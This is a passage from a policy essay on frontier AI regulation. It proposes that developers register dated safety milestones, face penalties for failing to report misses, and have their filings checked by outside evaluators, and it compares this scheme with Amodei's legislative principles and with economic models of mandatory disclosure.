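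It also matters who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposals include a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Having a public body assign evaluators, and rotating them regularly, would deal with much of the risk of capture. A California bill called the Assure Act would also place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

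### Penalties for silence

Verification reduces the penalty a rule needs. To deter the $47 million startup from hiding its missing prototype, a fine would have to exceed $438 million if the authorities caught one case in ten, but only $49 million if they caught nine in ten. The startup could not pay the larger fine, so without good verification no realistic fine would work.

A daily fine on the FDA's scale would be too small in either case. A startup that stayed silent for a year would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million in total, while its investor paid it about $129,000 a day. A rule could instead suspend the developer's permission to begin the next stage until it files the report. This penalty grows with the value of going ahead, and the regulator does not have to estimate that value.

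The rule should penalize silence and false reports, not the miss itself. A developer that expects to lose heavily by admitting a miss has a reason to lie about it, as in Green and Taylor's model. A missing safeguard may still justify halting the work, but the regulator should decide that on safety grounds.

### How current proposals compare

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes each of them.

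1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators would have access to each company's safety practices and risk controls.
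4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh adds that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Under the fifth principle, the law would block models whose safety and security had not improved along with their capabilities.

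| Part of a milestone rule | Closest element in Amodei's principles |
|---|---|
| Milestones and dates registered in advance | The risk assessment at the start of training could include them |
| Report due on each date | None; assessments follow training runs and internal use |
| Record of every test begun | Embedded evaluators could ask to see one |
| Notice of changes | None |
| Outside verification | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
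| Penalty larger than the gain from silence | Power to block training, internal use or release |
| Confidential filing | Sensitive information goes to evaluators or regulators |

The principles are strongest on checking and stopping, which are the weakest parts of current US law. They give less detail on what a developer must report unprompted between training runs. Anthropic's June proposals partly fill this gap with a risk report at least every six months. Adding dated milestones to the risk assessment would be a small change and give the embedded evaluators something definite to check.

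The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) starts from California's existing law. It recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These recommendations concern evaluation and incidents more than dated milestones, but the general approach, which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), suits a milestone rule well. The developer knows which safeguards it needs and how long they take to build, so it can write the milestones, and the state can concentrate on checking whether the developer meets them.

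Karpf (2026) objects to the source of these ideas, arguing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not be setting the pace for an industry in which Anthropic is ahead. A leader could benefit from rules that slow everyone else. But a duty to report missed milestones would burden Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, because it publishes more dated goals.

### Would a duty to report discourage testing?

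The most serious theoretical objection is that a developer forced to publish bad results may decide not to look for them. Matthews and Postlewaite made this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985).

Suppose investors value a system at 100 points if it is safe and at zero if it is not. There is an 80% chance it is safe, and a test costing two points would settle the question. With no duty to disclose, a system that investors believed was untested would be valued at 80. Its developer could secretly run the test, show a pass and hide a failure, which would raise the average valuation to 96 before the cost of the test. Investors foresee this and treat silence as failure. The developer therefore has to test, and everyone learns the result.

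Now suppose the law requires the developer to disclose any test it runs. Investors can then take silence to mean that it did not test, so they value a silent developer at 80. If the developer tests, it still gets 80 on average but pays two points for the test. It therefore skips the test, and investors learn less than they would without the law.

This perverse result requires that investors interpret silence correctly when disclosure is voluntary. If they cannot tell whether a company has tested, the comparison between mandatory and voluntary disclosure is closer. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) finds that a duty to disclose makes companies share more of what they know but gives them less reason to learn about risks, because they can no longer hide bad news. Either effect can be larger. The two rules are equivalent if companies must pay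 for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) adds that sellers who are free to hide results may test too much, so a drop in testing is not always a loss.

*Investment and information acquisition* (Migrow and Severinov, 2020) gives a reason to welcome some of that drop. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget between improving a project and testing it. The principal sees neither this split nor any tests the agent hides. Each unit spent on improvement produces another version with a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent keeps the best. Each unit spent on testing produces one result, and the chance of a pass equals the project's value.

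Suppose the agent has ten units and the principal will approve the project only if its expected value is above 0.8. The figures that follow are new calculations from the paper's formulas. An agent that can hide failures spends at most two units on improvement and at least eight on tests, because it needs many passes to convince a principal who suspects it of hiding failures. It wins approval less than half the time. An agent committed to disclosing every test spends eight units on improvement and two on tests. The principal sees only two tests, infers that the rest of the budget went into the project, and asks for just one pass. This agent wins approval 98% of the time.

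Full disclosure reduces testing in this example too, but the project is much better. Likewise, a developer that had to disclose every test would gain less from running dozens to collect passes, and could put that effort into the safeguard.

This argument does not help if the missing tests are the ones that would have revealed a danger. The direct remedy is to require the test as well as the report. In the example with investors, a developer that must test has nothing to gain from ignorance. The regulator would then have to choose the compulsory tests and keep the list current. Developers should also be free to explore risks outside the list without publishing every result, so a rule could keep exploratory tests in the confidential record. Developers would then have less reason to avoid these tests, and evaluators could still see the results.

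### Easier milestones

A developer that must report missed milestones can avoid misses by promising less, as OpenAI may already have done in the framework it wrote for SB 53. Weaker promises would be a loss if ambitious goals lead companies to do more than they otherwise would.

A rule that penalizes developers for not reporting missed goals, rather than for missing them, gives them less reason to register only a few. A developer that registers 40 goals and misses ten would owe no penalty as long as it reported all ten. It would still face bad publicity, so some developers would register fewer goals anyway.

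The regulator therefore also needs to set a minimum, which could be a list of subjects on which every developer must have a dated milestone, such as the security of model weights, monitoring of internal use and tests for loss of control. Developers would write the details, and readers could easily see if three companies promised to monitor all internal use and a fourth promised to monitor only "key" uses. The regulator could also refuse a milestone that is too easy, but only if the developer needs its permission for something. In medicine, for example, a regulator can refuse to approve a drug if the sponsor chose a trivial outcome, even if the trial succeeded.

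### What rivals and attackers could learn

Publishing a missed milestone can reveal information that others could exploit. If a company discloses that its monitoring is not working, a dishonest employee learns that this is a good time to steal something. A detailed account of a failed safeguard may help attackers get around it, and rivals could learn which research is going badly.

Most of this risk comes from the details, so a rule could divide each report into two parts. The public would see the milestone's subject and date, and whether the developer had met it. The regulator and the evaluators would also receive the test results, the reasons for any delay and the plan for meeting the milestone. If publishing even the public part would be dangerous, as it might be for a milestone on monitoring, the developer could ask to delay publication until it fixes the problem. The delay should have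 a fixed limit and require the regulator's consent, because a developer could otherwise call any embarrassing miss a security risk.

Investors and customers cannot react to reports that are filed confidentially, so confidentiality is safer where the regulator can block the next stage. Sharing some information with rivals may also be worthwhile, since Fudenberg and Koh found that racing firms sustain restraint more easily when they can see each other's progress.

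### Overreaction and neglect

Regulators may handle the reports badly. If six developers each register 40 milestones a year and miss a quarter of them, officials will receive 60 reports a year, more than one a week. Most will concern minor delays. Officials could treat every miss as a scandal, which would teach developers to hide later ones, or they could file the reports unread and overlook the few that matter. The FDA's record suggests that neglect is more likely.

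The regulator can limit both mistakes by announcing its responses in advance. For example, a first short delay might require only a new date and an explanation, while a second delay to the same milestone might bring in an evaluator. If the model already has a dangerous capability and the safeguard meant to contain it is missing, the developer would have to stop using the model until the safeguard was ready. Henry and Ottaviani's work on drug approval gives this approach some support, since their evaluator does better by committing to a standard than by deciding as results arrive. Amodei likewise wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined procedure, so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

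When responses are fixed in advance, a developer knows that a second delay will bring in an evaluator, so it will set its first new date very late. The regulator could discourage this by requiring an interim report whenever the new date is more than, say, three months away.

### Developers outside the rule

A rule can hurt the companies that follow it if their rivals do not have to. Filing a report takes little time, but a resulting halt can last weeks. According to Parekh, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A six-week halt would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

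Amodei's answer is to combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centers, and stronger security for models and research secrets. These measures might preserve the lead, but they would not make Chinese developers report anything. A country can require reports from foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does, but it has little power over a model that a company uses only at home.

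Rivals within the United States are easier to reach. A federal law would cover all of them, but it is uncertain whether one will pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. State laws can have much of the same effect in the meantime, since the large developers all want customers in California and New York.

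Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares startups the paperwork but could let a fast-growing one miss milestones unnoticed. The trial data suggest that small organisations would also comply least. A rule could apply once a company plans a training run above a certain size, whatever its revenue, so that it has to register its milestones before it has a dangerous model.
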